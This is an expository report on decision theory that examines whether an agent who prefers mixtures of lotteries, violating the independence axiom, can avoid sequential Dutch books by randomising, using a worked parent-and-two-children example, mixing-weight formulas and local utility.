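# Randomising between lotteries as a defence against Dutch books

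## Lotteries, the independence axiom and the charge of exploitability

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or should choose, when they are unsure what will follow. Its standard account of choice under risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, is expected utility theory. Each outcome has a numerical value, its utility, and the agent chooses the option with the largest sum of utilities weighted by their probabilities. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, traces the theory to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and its revival to 1947, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from a few axioms about preference.

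Most criticism since then has targeted one of those axioms, independence. Some agents who violate it rank a coin toss between two options above both options, which an expected-utility maximiser never does. Critics of such agents charge that a trader can lead them to a sure loss through a series of trades, each of which they find acceptable. One reply is that an agent who likes coin tosses can avoid this loss by tossing a coin whenever a trader offers her a choice.

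### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. An outcome that is certain to occur counts as a lottery that assigns it probability 1. If A and B are lotteries and p is a probability, the mixture pA + (1−p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

A mixture has two stages. The first draw settles which lottery the agent gets, and the second plays that lottery out. Reducing a compound lottery means multiplying the probabilities through and treating it as a single draw. Suppose A pays $100 with probability 1/2 and B pays $100 with probability 1/4. A fair coin toss between them then pays $100 with probability ½·½ + ½·¼ = 3/8, and an agent who accepts reduction is indifferent between the toss and a single draw with a 3/8 chance. Reduction matters here because the trader in the exploitation stories acts between the two stages, and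 the agent attached no importance to that interval when she valued the lottery at the start.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
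- Independence: if she prefers A to B, then she prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p above zero.

Authors count these axioms differently. Starmer treats the first two as one "ordering" axiom, as does Green (1987) in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds reduction as a fifth. Independence also comes in several strengths. Green's version says that if F and G are equally good, they stay equally good after mixing with the same H, and Gustafsson (2022) distinguishes several more in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Given the other axioms, the version in the list implies Green's, and both appear below.

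The usual argument for independence considers each branch separately. With probability 1−p the agent gets C whichever mixture she chose, so that branch gives her no reason to favour either. In the other branch she gets A or B, and she prefers A. The argument is good if a lottery's value can be assessed one branch at a time, which critics of independence deny.

### Why independence makes V linear

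Completeness, transitivity and continuity together guarantee a function V that gives every lottery a number, with higher numbers for lotteries the agent likes more. These three axioms don't fix the shape of V, but adding independence does, and the derivation is short.

Let b be the best outcome and w the worst. By continuity, every outcome x is exactly as good to the agent as some mixture of b and w; let u(x) be the probability of b in that mixture. Now take a lottery that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and swap each outcome for its equivalent mixture, one at a time. By independence, in the indifference version, no swap changes how much she likes the whole. By reduction, what is left at the end is one lottery between b and w, in which the chance of b is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). A larger chance of b is better (independence again), so this sum ranks the lotteries and can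 serve as V. It is expected utility, with u as the utility function. It also follows that

V(pA + (1−p)B) = pV(A) + (1−p)V(B),

which is what "linear in the probabilities" means. The value of a mixture is an average of the values of its parts, and an average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers.

People's actual choices often don't fit expected utility theory. Starmer describes the common ratio effect, a pattern that Maurice Allais discovered in the 1950s. Many people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If the utility of $4,000 is 1 and the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference puts the utility of $3,000 above 0.8. A 25% chance of $3,000 is then worth more than 0.2, which is the value of a 20% chance of $4,000. The second preference requires the opposite, so no utilities fit both. Starmer notes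 other evidence that casts doubt on whether people who choose this way have a stable ranking. If they do, their preferences are non-linear, meaning that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and can be represented by a V, but violates independence.

### Quasi-convex and quasi-concave preferences

Preferences can depart from linearity in two directions, and only one of them involves a liking for randomising between lotteries. Both can be shown on a diagram of all the lotteries over three outcomes, a worst, a middling and a best one. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome and the vertical axis shows the probability of the best; the middling outcome gets whatever probability remains. Every lottery is a point in a right-angled triangle, and the agent does better as she moves up and to the left. The mixtures of two lotteries form the straight line between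 their points.

An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent ranks equally. These curves are parallel straight lines for an expected-utility maximiser, but they can bend if the agent's preferences violate independence.

Preferences are quasi-convex if no mixture is better than the best lottery in it, so that V(pA + (1−p)B) is at most the larger of V(A) and V(B). In the triangle, the indifference curves bulge up and to the left, and the straight line between two points on a curve runs along the curve or on its worse side. Preferences are quasi-concave if no mixture is worse than the worst lottery in it, so that V(pA + (1−p)B) is at least the smaller of V(A) and V(B). The curves then bulge down and to the right, and the line between two points on a curve runs along it or on its better side. An agent has a preference for mixing if some mixture is better than every lottery in it, which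 happens exactly when quasi-convexity fails.

Indifference curves that are straight but not parallel satisfy both definitions and still violate independence. The common ratio effect is consistent with such curves, so a person can make Allais's choices without wanting to randomise between lotteries.

Sources use "convex" in opposite senses. "Quasi-convex" above describes the function V, as it does in Green's paper. But economists also call preferences "convex" when the set of options at least as good as a given one is a convex set, which makes V quasi-*concave*. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) use this second sense in *Difficult Decisions* when they list "hedging (convexity)", meaning a liking for mixtures, among the reasons people randomise on purpose. Some forum authors also reverse the terms, and a commenter under the post *the case for convexity* complained that its definition was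 the opposite of everyone else's. In the closing remarks, Green also writes "quasi concavity" where the theorems are about quasi-convexity, apparently by mistake. It is therefore safest to check whether a source means that mixtures can be better than their parts or that they cannot.

### Three ways to a sure loss

People use "Dutch book" and "money pump" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. This report gives three set-ups separate names because each exploits a different part of an agent's mind.

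A Dutch book in the original sense is a set of simultaneous bets that exploits incoherent beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey. A supplement in the same encyclopedia gives a simple example in which someone believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51, pays 51 cents for a $1 bet on each, and so spends $1.02 to receive a certain $1. Other versions use bets made at different times and target the way a person revises her beliefs. None of these arguments applies to an agent whose probabilities are coherent but who values lotteries in an unusual way.

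The classic money pump exploits cyclic preferences. In Gustafsson's example, a candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean charges her $20 a swap, and after three swaps she holds the contract she began with and is $60 poorer. A candidate who foresees the whole scheme will stop after the first swap, though Gustafsson shows that a dean who rearranges the offers can still exploit her. None of this works directly on an agent with non-linear preferences as defined above, because she ranks lotteries by a number and so cannot have cyclic preferences.

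A sequential Dutch book is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves her worse off than at the start whatever the outcome. It can work even if her probabilities are coherent and her preferences are not cyclic. In Green's account, an outsider who knows the agent's preferences can present the risk she faces as a compound lottery that resolves in stages. Between stages, the outsider can make a replacement offer, which exchanges the remaining risk for something she prefers. Economists had long said that anyone who violates independence could "make book against himself" in this way, but Green found no written version of the argument. His theorems narrow down which non-linear preferences it applies to.

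The agent may never meet such a trader, and could refuse to deal if she did. Schwarz answers, about the cyclic case, that the possibility still matters because the agent's preferences lead her to a result worse than one she could have had by choosing differently; the loss of money is not itself the problem. This counts against her preferences, and not just her information, only if the trader knows no more than she does. The abstract of Rabinowicz's *Levi on money pumps and diachronic Dutch books* includes that condition in its definition of the whole family of arguments.

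### Separability and dynamic consistency

The sequential Dutch book argument needs an assumption about how the agent chooses once part of the uncertainty is resolved. Two rival principles could serve as this assumption, and both sound like common sense.

Separability is the principle that a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on branches already ruled out. Much of the literature calls it consequentialism, though it is unrelated to the moral theory of that name. Gustafsson calls it Decision-Tree Separability and assumes it until late in his book, where he defends it against challengers. Dynamic consistency means following, at each later point, the plan that was best at the start.

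Schwarz retells an example from the economist Mark Machina in which dynamic consistency and separability conflict. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a fair coin for the treat than give it outright to either child. Suppose she tosses the coin and it favours Abbie. Dynamic consistency requires her to give Abbie the treat, since that was the plan. Separability requires her to disregard the past toss, which leaves her with the same choice as before, so she would rather toss again. An expected-utility maximiser never faces this conflict. Peter Hammond proved something close to the converse, that an agent who satisfies both principles in every decision problem must maximise expected utility. A defender of non-linear preferences must therefore give up one of the principles in at least some decision problems.

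### The parent example

The following case, constructed for this text, puts numbers on the mother's predicament. An outcome is a pair of benefits, the first child's and then the second's. Three outcomes matter most:

- A = (0.9, 0.1), which favours the first child;
- B = (0.1, 0.9), which favours the second;
- K = (0.45, 0.45), the parent's starting endowment, which she keeps if she turns down every offer.

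The parent values a lottery at V, the first child's expected benefit multiplied by the second child's. So V(A) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, V(B) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and V(K) = 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. She prefers K to A or B, even though A and B each provide a total benefit of 1 and K only 0.9, because the product is small when one child can expect almost nothing.

Her ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, since V is a number that varies smoothly with the probabilities, but it violates independence. She is indifferent between A and B, so by independence she should also be indifferent between a half-and-half mixture of A with A and a half-and-half mixture of B with A. The first mixture is still A, so its V is 0.09. The second gives each child an expected benefit of 0.5, so its V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

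An expected-utility theorist might reply that the parent really cares about fairness, so "0.9 to the first child after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "0.9 to the first child because the parent said so". Schwarz recommends checking for such differences first whenever a case seems to refute the theory. This is reasonable, but Gustafsson points out that without some limit on redescription, any sequence of choices would pass as rational. The example rules out this redescription by stipulating that outcomes are pairs of benefits and nothing else.

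The parent always prefers more for either child, provided the other can expect something. By her own standards, then, she suffers a sure loss if a chain of trades takes her from K to a position in which both children get less than 0.45 however the coins land.

The parent will gladly give up K for a fair toss between A and B. Once the coin has landed, she holds A or B, both of which she ranks far below K, so the trader can then offer her a replacement that is worse than K but that she prefers to what she holds. Gustafsson holds that arguments of this kind show that violating independence is irrational, but the forum post *On The Independence Axiom* denies that dropping the axiom makes an agent exploitable. Unlike the candidate in the dean's office, the parent does not have to answer a trader with yes or no. If she may toss a coin whenever a trader offers her a choice, can the trader still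 lead her to a sure loss?

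## When a mixture of two lotteries is better than both

A coin toss can protect the parent only if she has a reason to toss the coin. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason, because her V is linear in the probabilities. If she prefers A to B, moving any probability from A to B lowers the mixture's value. If she is indifferent between them, she can toss a coin but gains nothing by it.

A neighbour agrees with the parent about every certain outcome, valuing each at the product of the two children's benefits, but she values a lottery at the *expected* product. Unlike the parent, she is an expected-utility maximiser, with the product as her utility function. A fair toss between A and B is worth only 0.09 to her, the same as A or B, because she cares how equal the children's benefits turn out to be, and one child will end up with almost nothing whichever way the coin lands. The parent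 multiplies the children's expected benefits, so she values the toss at 0.25 because it gives them equal prospects.

### The best mixing weight

Suppose A gives the children a₁ and a₂, and B gives them b₁ and b₂. Let A be better for the first child and B better for the second, so that a₁ > b₁ and b₂ > a₂. If the parent gives A the mixing weight p, the first child expects b₁ + p(a₁−b₁) and the second expects b₂ − p(b₂−a₂). Multiplying these and rearranging gives

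V(pA + (1−p)B) = pV(A) + (1−p)V(B) + p(1−p)(a₁−b₁)(b₂−a₂).

The first two terms are the weighted average that an expected-utility maximiser would get. The last term is the effect of mixing, which is positive here because the lotteries favour different children. In the parent example it equals 0.64p(1−p), which peaks at 0.16 for an even mixture and raises V from 0.09 to 0.25. If one lottery were better for both children, the term would be negative.

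A positive bonus doesn't guarantee that some mixture beats both lotteries, since the better lottery may be so far ahead that any move away from it costs more than the bonus brings in. The best weight comes from differentiating V with respect to p:

V′(p) = (a₁−b₁)[b₂ − p(b₂−a₂)] − (b₂−a₂)[b₁ + p(a₁−b₁)].

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives

p* = ½[b₂/(b₂−a₂) − b₁/(a₁−b₁)].

The second derivative is −2(a₁−b₁)(b₂−a₂), which is negative, so p* gives a maximum. The formula can give a value of p* below 0 or above 1, which is not a probability. If p* is below 0, the parent does best to take B outright, and if it is above 1, she does best to take A outright.

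For A = (0.9, 0.1) and B = (0.1, 0.9), the formula gives a weight on A of ½(1.125 − 0.125) = ½. If B is instead (0.2, 0.6), the parent values it at 0.12, compared with 0.09 for A. The best weight on A is still 16/35, or about 0.46, even though she likes A less, and the mixture is worth about 0.193. If B is (0.6, 0.5), with a value of 0.30, the formula gives a negative weight, −0.375, so she takes B without a toss.

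She will move some probability from B to A if and only if the first child's proportional gain, (a₁−b₁)/b₁, is larger than the second child's proportional loss, (b₂−a₂)/b₂. Moving from (0.6, 0.5) to A would raise the first child's benefit by 50% and cut the second child's by 80%, so she stays where she is.

### Which non-linear preferences favour mixing

The parent's V is one of many that violate independence, and economists have proposed most of the others to explain choices like Allais's. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent who can randomise over any set of lotteries and picks the randomisation that gives her the best lottery overall. The shape of her V determines whether she ever picks a real mixture.

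In one large family of models, a mixture of two lotteries is never strictly better than both. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, replaces independence with a weaker axiom, betweenness, which he takes from Chew Soo Hong. Betweenness requires that if the agent prefers A to B, every mixture of the two lies strictly between them in her ranking, and that if she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between them and every mixture. Her indifference curves are then straight but need not be parallel, and V is both quasi-convex and quasi-concave. She behaves like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function changes from one indifference curve to the next.

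Weighted utility, which Chew analysed, is a special case that is easy to compute. Each outcome has a utility and a weight, and V is the average utility after multiplying each probability by the outcome's weight. For example, an agent might assign utilities of 0 to nothing, 0.7 to $3,000 and 1 to $4,000, with a weight of 2 on nothing and 1 on each prize. She then values $3,000 for sure at 0.7 and an 80% chance of $4,000 at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.667. She values a 20% chance of $4,000 at 0.2/(0.2 + 1.6) ≈ 0.111 and a 25% chance of $3,000 at 0.175/1.75 = 0.1. So she prefers the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the chance of $4,000 in the second, which is the common ratio effect. But the value of a mixture is an average of the values of its parts, with the probabilities adjusted, so tossing a coin between two lotteries is never better for her than taking the one she values more.

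Other agents are averse to the toss. In rank-dependent utility, the agent applies a weighting function f to the chance of getting *at least* a given prize. With the same utilities as before, her value for a lottery is

V = 0.7 × f(chance of at least $3,000) + 0.3 × f(chance of $4,000).

If f is convex, she underweights the chance of doing well, and economists call her pessimistic. Mixing two lotteries averages their chances of reaching each prize. Because f is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values, so the mixture is worth at most the average of the two lotteries' values.

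Let f(q) = q/(2−q), which is convex. The pessimistic agent then assigns all four of Allais's lotteries the same values as the weighted-utility agent above, so their answers to Allais's questions would not be enough to tell them apart. Both also value a 14/17 chance of $4,000 (about 82%) at exactly 0.7, the same as $3,000 for sure. The weighted-utility agent values a fair toss between those two options at 0.7 as well, but the pessimistic agent values it at about 0.664 and would give something up to avoid it.

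A mean–variance agent, who values a money lottery at its mean minus some multiple k of its variance, also dislikes mixing. If two lotteries have different means, choosing the first with probability p and the second otherwise adds uncertainty about which mean she will get. The variance of the mixture is the weighted average of the two variances plus p(1−p) times the squared difference between the means, so she loses k times that extra amount. The parent's bonus is the same kind of term with the opposite sign. Both functions are quadratic in the probabilities, so a quadratic V can represent either a liking for mixing or a dislike of it. In *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991) discuss a class of functions that includes quadratic ones. They count it as an advantage of this class that it can separate an agent's attitude to risk from her attitude to randomisation.

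Aversion to mixing can arise even under ordinary expected utility if the agent has to prepare before she learns the result. Someone who must pack tonight would rather know whether she is going to the beach or to the mountains than have a coin decide tomorrow. For each way of packing, her expected utility is linear in the probabilities. Her V is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Dekel notes that preferences derived in this way are quasi-convex in general.

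Other models favour mixing. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the example of a product of two positive expected utilities, which includes the parent's case. The logarithm of this product is concave because it is the sum of the logarithms of two functions that are linear in the probabilities. Taking logarithms does not make the parent an expected-utility maximiser, because the logarithm of an expectation is not the expectation of a logarithm.

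Cautious expected utility is another of their examples. The agent has several utility functions for money. For each one, she finds the sure amount that is as good as the lottery, and she values the lottery at the smallest of these amounts. Suppose one lottery is worth $10 by her first utility function and $20 by her second, and another lottery is worth $20 by the first and $10 by the second. She values each lottery at $10. A coin toss between them is worth more than $10 by both functions, so she prefers it to either lottery. If such an agent has finitely many utility functions, she strictly wants to randomise in some choices if and only if she violates expected utility in Allais's direction.

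Rank-dependent agents can also favour some mixtures if f is not convex throughout. Experimenters commonly estimate an "inverse-S" shape for f, which overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Where that curve is concave, the inequality above is reversed.

Many agents who make Allais's choices therefore gain nothing from the randomising defence. If a trader can exploit them, they need a different reply.

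### Why someone might want the draw

The best-known reason to prefer a mixture is fairness between people. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised it against John Harsanyi's theorem that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities if society's preferences obey the expected-utility axioms and respect those of its members. Suppose an indivisible good, such as a kidney, must go to one of two people, and society is indifferent about which. The independence axiom then implies that society must also be indifferent between tossing a coin for the kidney and giving it to the first person outright. Diamond thought the toss strictly better, because it gives the second person a chance.

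Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, lists two replies by Harsanyi. The first is that a lottery doesn't make the allocation equal, since one person still ends up with everything and the other with nothing. That is true, but Diamond's claim was that the loser is owed a chance, not that the final allocation would be equal. Harsanyi just assumes that chances don't matter once the result is in. His second reply answers the suggestion that a lottery makes the choice morally easier for the decider. He warned her not to fool herself, because she doesn't have to follow the coin. This reply is more awkward for the parent, because she too is free to ignore the coin once it has landed, which is when the trader makes the tempting offer.

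Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep much of Harsanyi's framework but change the axioms to allow for this kind of fairness. The resulting welfare function is quadratic and strictly quasi-concave in people's utilities, so a planner who is indifferent between two unequal allocations can strictly prefer to draw lots.

The same mathematics can describe a single person with several aims. Scott Garrabrant calls an agent geometrically rational if she ranks lotteries by a score based on some probability distribution over utility functions with values between 0 and 1. A lottery's score is the geometric mean of its expected utilities under these functions, weighted by the distribution. If the distribution puts all its weight on one function, she is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If it puts half its weight on each of two functions, the score is the square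 root of the product of the two expected utilities, so she ranks lotteries exactly as the parent does.

The weights need not be equal. If the first aim has weight w and the second has 1−w, the derivation above gives

p* = w × b₂/(b₂−a₂) − (1−w) × b₁/(a₁−b₁),

again cut off at 0 and 1. A parent who gave the first child a weight of 0.7 would choose A with probability 0.75.

It's less clear that a single person should treat her aims as the parent treats her children. A child who loses the toss at least had a fair chance, but it is odd to say this of a wish to travel. Garrabrant nonetheless thinks individuals can reasonably act this way towards their different kinds of preference. In either case the toss is a substitute for sharing. The parent tosses a coin only when she can't divide the benefits well enough. She is indifferent between a fair toss of A against B and a guaranteed 0.5 for each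 child, and she would take a guaranteed 0.51 for each over any toss between A and B.

Wei Dai arrived at a preference for mixing in a different way, by asking how two agents with rival goals could merge into one. In his example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favoured item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and they could both fail by fighting a destructive war or splitting the universe in half. Merging would avoid the war, so they consider building a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The successor would pursue whichever goal scored higher, however slightly, and ignore the other, so the AI whose goal lost would refuse to merge. To get both to agree, the successor would have to rank a coin toss between paperclips and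 staples above either result for certain, which no expected-utility maximiser does.

The coin does not have to be fair. Suppose the paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.5 and the staple AI with probability 0.2. In John Nash's bargaining solution, the parties maximise the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. If p is the probability of paperclips, they maximise (p − 0.5)(1 − p − 0.2), which gives p = 0.65. Each side is then 0.15 better off than at war.

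The two AIs could merge without giving up expected utility maximisation. They could toss a coin that both trust, and only then build a successor that maximises the winner's utility function. This successor has linear preferences, so nobody can exploit it through its attitude to mixtures. The difficulty is that the losing AI must still hand over its power after the toss. If a group can bind its members to comply, it can get the benefit of a draw without a non-linear successor.

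### Choosing at random on purpose

People who face the same choice several times often choose differently each time. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, explained how they could do this while following a stable ranking. Someone whose V is quasi-concave may get a better lottery by varying her answer than by repeating it. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) found a positive correlation between choosing mixtures and varying answers to repeated choices, which gives some support to this explanation.

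Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues turned Machina's idea into a testable theory. Their agent values a coin toss only for the distribution of outcomes it produces, which means she accepts the reduction of compound lotteries. The theory's main prediction is that she will sometimes violate regularity, the condition that removing an option from a menu never makes any remaining option less likely to be chosen.

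The parent's case shows why. If she is offered A, B and a third option R that gives each child 0.49 for certain, her best mixture is still the fair toss between A and B, worth 0.25, so she picks A half the time and never picks R. If B is then removed, the formula for p* gives A a weight of only about 3%, because A and B were valuable together and neither is worth much alone. Without B, A is a poor way to help the second child, and R is nearly as good as the toss she has lost.

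This separates deliberate randomising from the leading alternative, random utility, in which a person's tastes fluctuate and she chooses whatever suits her current taste. If A suits her best among three options, it still does after one of the others is removed, so random utility satisfies regularity.

The parent's randomising also differs from breaking a tie. An expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between two options may toss a coin, but she will stop as soon as one of them becomes slightly worse. If the trader makes A slightly worse by mixing in a 1% chance that both children get nothing, the parent still randomises, and her best weight on A falls from 50% to about 49.9%. Her randomising isn't a mistake either. Someone whose hand slips when she chooses would welcome a device that prevented it, but the parent would be worse off if someone forced her to choose A or B outright.

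In game theory, players more commonly randomise to avoid being predictable. A penalty taker mixes left and right because a goalkeeper who could predict the shot would save it. If she is an expected-utility maximiser, she is indifferent between the two sides in equilibrium, and she would have no reason to toss a coin if the goalkeeper had already committed to a dive. The parent strictly prefers to toss even though no opponent is trying to guess her choice. Lucia (2024), in work with Marco Loseto, calls a mixed equilibrium "strict" when the players strictly prefer randomising in this way. By contrast, Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe players with strictly quasi-convex preferences. Such a player always prefers at least one of her pure strategies to a mixture, so if a game has no equilibrium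 without mixing, it has no equilibrium when she plays it.

A coin can also help someone who doesn't know the probabilities. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and she wins a prize if she names the colour of the next ball drawn. If she names red, she doesn't know her chance of winning. If she lets a fair coin decide which colour to name, her chance is one half whatever the urn contains. The parent knows every probability, so she prefers mixing for a different reason.

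### Whether anyone can randomise her own act

Some people object that an agent can't randomise what she does. When she acts, she knows what she is doing, so the act has probability 1. If she gave it probability ½, she would be ignoring something she knows.

To randomise, the parent only has to let a coin toss determine whether she gets A or B, and she does that with probability 1. The objection therefore fails, though it would succeed if randomising meant that her will wavered between the two lotteries. She doesn't know how the coin will land when she decides to use it, but from her point of view this is no stranger than buying a lottery ticket. The coin needn't be random in any deep physical sense. A toss that someone made yesterday would do, as long as neither she nor the trader knows the result.

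She can also use an ordinary coin for uneven weights. To give A the weight 16/35, she writes 16/35 as a binary fraction and tosses the coin once for each digit, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. She stops at the first toss that differs from its digit. If that toss is 0 and the digit is 1, she takes A. Otherwise she takes B. This gives A a probability of exactly 16/35 and takes two tosses on average.

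The objection does have some force after the coin has landed, because the parent then knows the result and can decide again before acting on it. The value of 0.25 is for tossing the coin and then following the result. If she would always ignore the result when the coin landed for B, for example, then even with a fair coin she never had a fair toss between A and B.

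## How an offer made before the draw changes the best mixing weight

A fair toss is the parent's best choice when A gives the children (0.9, 0.1) and B gives them (0.1, 0.9). A trader can offer to replace A or B before she chooses the mixing weight, after she fixes the weight but before the draw, or after the draw. The effect of earlier offers explains why a trader who wants to exploit her waits until after the draw.

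She has fixed the weight once she can no longer change the odds, for instance because she has given both lotteries and the coin to a third party. She loses nothing by waiting for the toss, because she has nothing to prepare before she knows the result.

### Offers that arrive before she chooses the weight

Suppose the trader announces before the draw that if she gets A, it will become A⁺ = (0.9, 0.4). She is then mixing A⁺ with B, and the formula for p* gives A⁺ a weight of ½(1.8 − 0.125) = 0.8375. The first child then expects 0.77 and the second about 0.481, so V is about 0.371. If she learns instead that A will shrink to A⁻ = (0.5, 0.1), the best weight is ½(1.125 − 0.25) = 0.4375 and V is about 0.151.

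The weight rises in the first case because moving probability from B to A⁺ raises the first child's expected benefit by a larger percentage than it lowers the second's. In an even mixture of A⁺ and B, the children's expected benefits are 0.5 and 0.65. Moving one percentage point of probability to A⁺ raises the first by 0.008, or 1.6%, and lowers the second by 0.005, or less than 0.8%. The parent multiplies the two expectations, so she gains by moving probability until the percentage gain and loss are equal, which happens when A⁺ has probability 0.8375. With A⁻ in place of A⁺, the even mixture gives expected benefits of 0.3 and 0.5. The same move raises the first by 1.3% and lowers the second by 1.6%, so she moves probability towards B instead.

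The improvement shifts the weight by about 0.34 and the cut shifts it by only about 0.06, even though the cut is the larger change in benefit. Rewriting the formula for p* shows the reason:

p* = ½ + [V(A) − V(B)] / [2(a₁−b₁)(b₂−a₂)].

The numerator is the difference between the value of taking A alone and the value of taking B alone. The second child's extra 0.3 comes in an outcome that gives the first child 0.9, so it raises the value of A from 0.09 to 0.36. It also makes A less lopsided, which lowers the product (a₁−b₁)(b₂−a₂) from 0.64 to 0.4, so she loses less by moving away from the even mixture. The cut takes 0.4 from the first child in an outcome that gives the second child 0.1, so the value of A falls only from 0.09 to 0.05.

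If A and B are equally good, the numerator is zero and the best weight is one half. This agrees with Epstein and Segal, who derive from their axioms that if society is indifferent between two lotteries and at least one of its members is not, the even mixture is the unique best randomisation. So replacing A with an equally good lottery can make randomising much less valuable without changing the best weight. If A becomes (0.3, 0.3), its value is still 0.09 and the parent still tosses a fair coin, but the toss is worth 0.12 instead of 0.25, because A now does much less for the first child.

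She may be unsure whether the trader will keep the promise. By reduction, an A that becomes A⁺ with probability ½ is a lottery that gives the children expected benefits of 0.9 and 0.25. If she must choose a weight without learning more, the formula gives about 0.63.

The formula also implies that improving A for either child never lowers its weight. This isn't true of everyone who likes mixing. Suppose a second parent values a lottery at the *lower* of the two children's expected benefits. She also tosses a fair coin between A and B. If A improves to (1.3, 0.1), the first parent raises its weight to about 0.52, but the second cuts it to 0.4. She can now provide for the first child with a smaller chance of A, and she uses the probability this frees to help the other child. Raymond and Song (2026), in *Risk and Monotone Comparative Statics without Independence*, look for conditions under which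 well-known results about how choices respond to changed circumstances extend from expected utility to other preferences, and apply their results to portfolios and precautionary saving.

If the change is large enough, the parent stops mixing. If A gives the first child 0.9 and the second more than about 0.476, she takes A outright. If A gives the second child 0.1 and the first less than about 0.189, she takes B outright. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) describes a similar pattern for an agent who is unsure of an event's probability and can mix bets. Mixing is optimal for her over an interval of terms, provided her beliefs don't reduce to a single probability.

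### Offers that arrive after she has fixed the weight

Suppose she has already committed to a fair toss when the trader improves A to A⁺. The children now expect 0.5 and 0.65, so V rises from 0.25 to 0.325, less than the 0.371 she could have had with the best mixing weight. She would even prefer to cancel the toss and take A⁺ outright, which is worth 0.36.

The difference between 0.371 and 0.325 is the value of hearing the offer in time. Because V is quadratic in p, an agent stuck at weight p instead of p* loses exactly

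(a₁−b₁)(b₂−a₂)(p* − p)².

For A⁺ the loss is 0.4 × 0.3375², or about 0.046. V only ranks lotteries, so this number means little by itself. In terms of benefits, she would give up about 0.0375 of each child's expected benefit to hear of the offer in time. For A⁻ the loss is only about 0.001, because her best weight hardly changes.

Early notice of the offer can't hurt the parent here, since she can keep the weight at one half. According to standard arguments, information can have negative value for people who violate expected utility. But Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that its value is never negative as long as it doesn't compromise information the person was otherwise expecting. Learning the trader's terms early doesn't compromise any information the parent was expecting.

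A⁺ is better than A for one child and no worse for the other, so she welcomes it before or after the draw. Other replacements, such as M = (0.31, 0.31), are harder to judge. On its own, M is worth 0.0961 and A is worth 0.09, so she would choose M if she had to take one of them. But if she replaces A with M in the fair toss, the children expect 0.205 and 0.605, and V falls from 0.25 to about 0.124. Adjusting the weights before the toss would barely help, since the best mixture of M and B is also worth about 0.124.

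The reversal arises because, in the toss, B already benefits the second child, while A is the first child's only chance of a large benefit. Choosing M over A means giving up 0.59 for the first child to gain 0.21 for the second. This is a good exchange when the second child would otherwise get 0.1, but a poor one when that child can already expect 0.5.

This can't happen under independence. The parent's neighbour, who maximises the expected product, also values M at 0.0961 and A at 0.09. Replacing A with M in a fair toss therefore raises her V by half the difference, whatever the other half of the toss contains. Green observes that when V is non-linear, a lottery can get worse even if each part is replaced by something at least as good.

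Before the draw, the parent can protect herself by judging each offer by its effect on the whole lottery and accepting only those that don't lower V. No series of such offers can leave her with a lower V than she started with. If the trader offers in advance to give her M instead of A if the coin favours A, she refuses.

### Local utility

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, introduced a way to work out what a replacement is worth inside a given lottery. A smooth V is approximately linear near any one lottery, just as a smooth curve looks straight from close up. For small changes, the agent therefore behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. The utility function that describes her behaviour near a lottery is her local utility, and it differs from one lottery to another.

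For the parent it is easy to derive. Suppose her current lottery gives the children expected benefits e₁ and e₂, and a change to the lottery shifts these by d₁ and d₂. Multiplying out, V changes by

e₂d₁ + e₁d₂ + d₁d₂.

If both shifts are small, the last term is negligible, so near this lottery she values an outcome (x, y) at e₂x + e₁y. She weights each child's benefit by what the *other* child can expect, so she gives more weight to the child who currently expects less.

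At the fair toss between A and B, the local utility is 0.5x + 0.5y, which gives A and B a score of 0.5 each and M a score of 0.31. If she has only A, the local utility is 0.1x + 0.9y, which gives A 0.18 and M 0.31. M therefore scores higher than A when she has only A, but lower when she has the toss.

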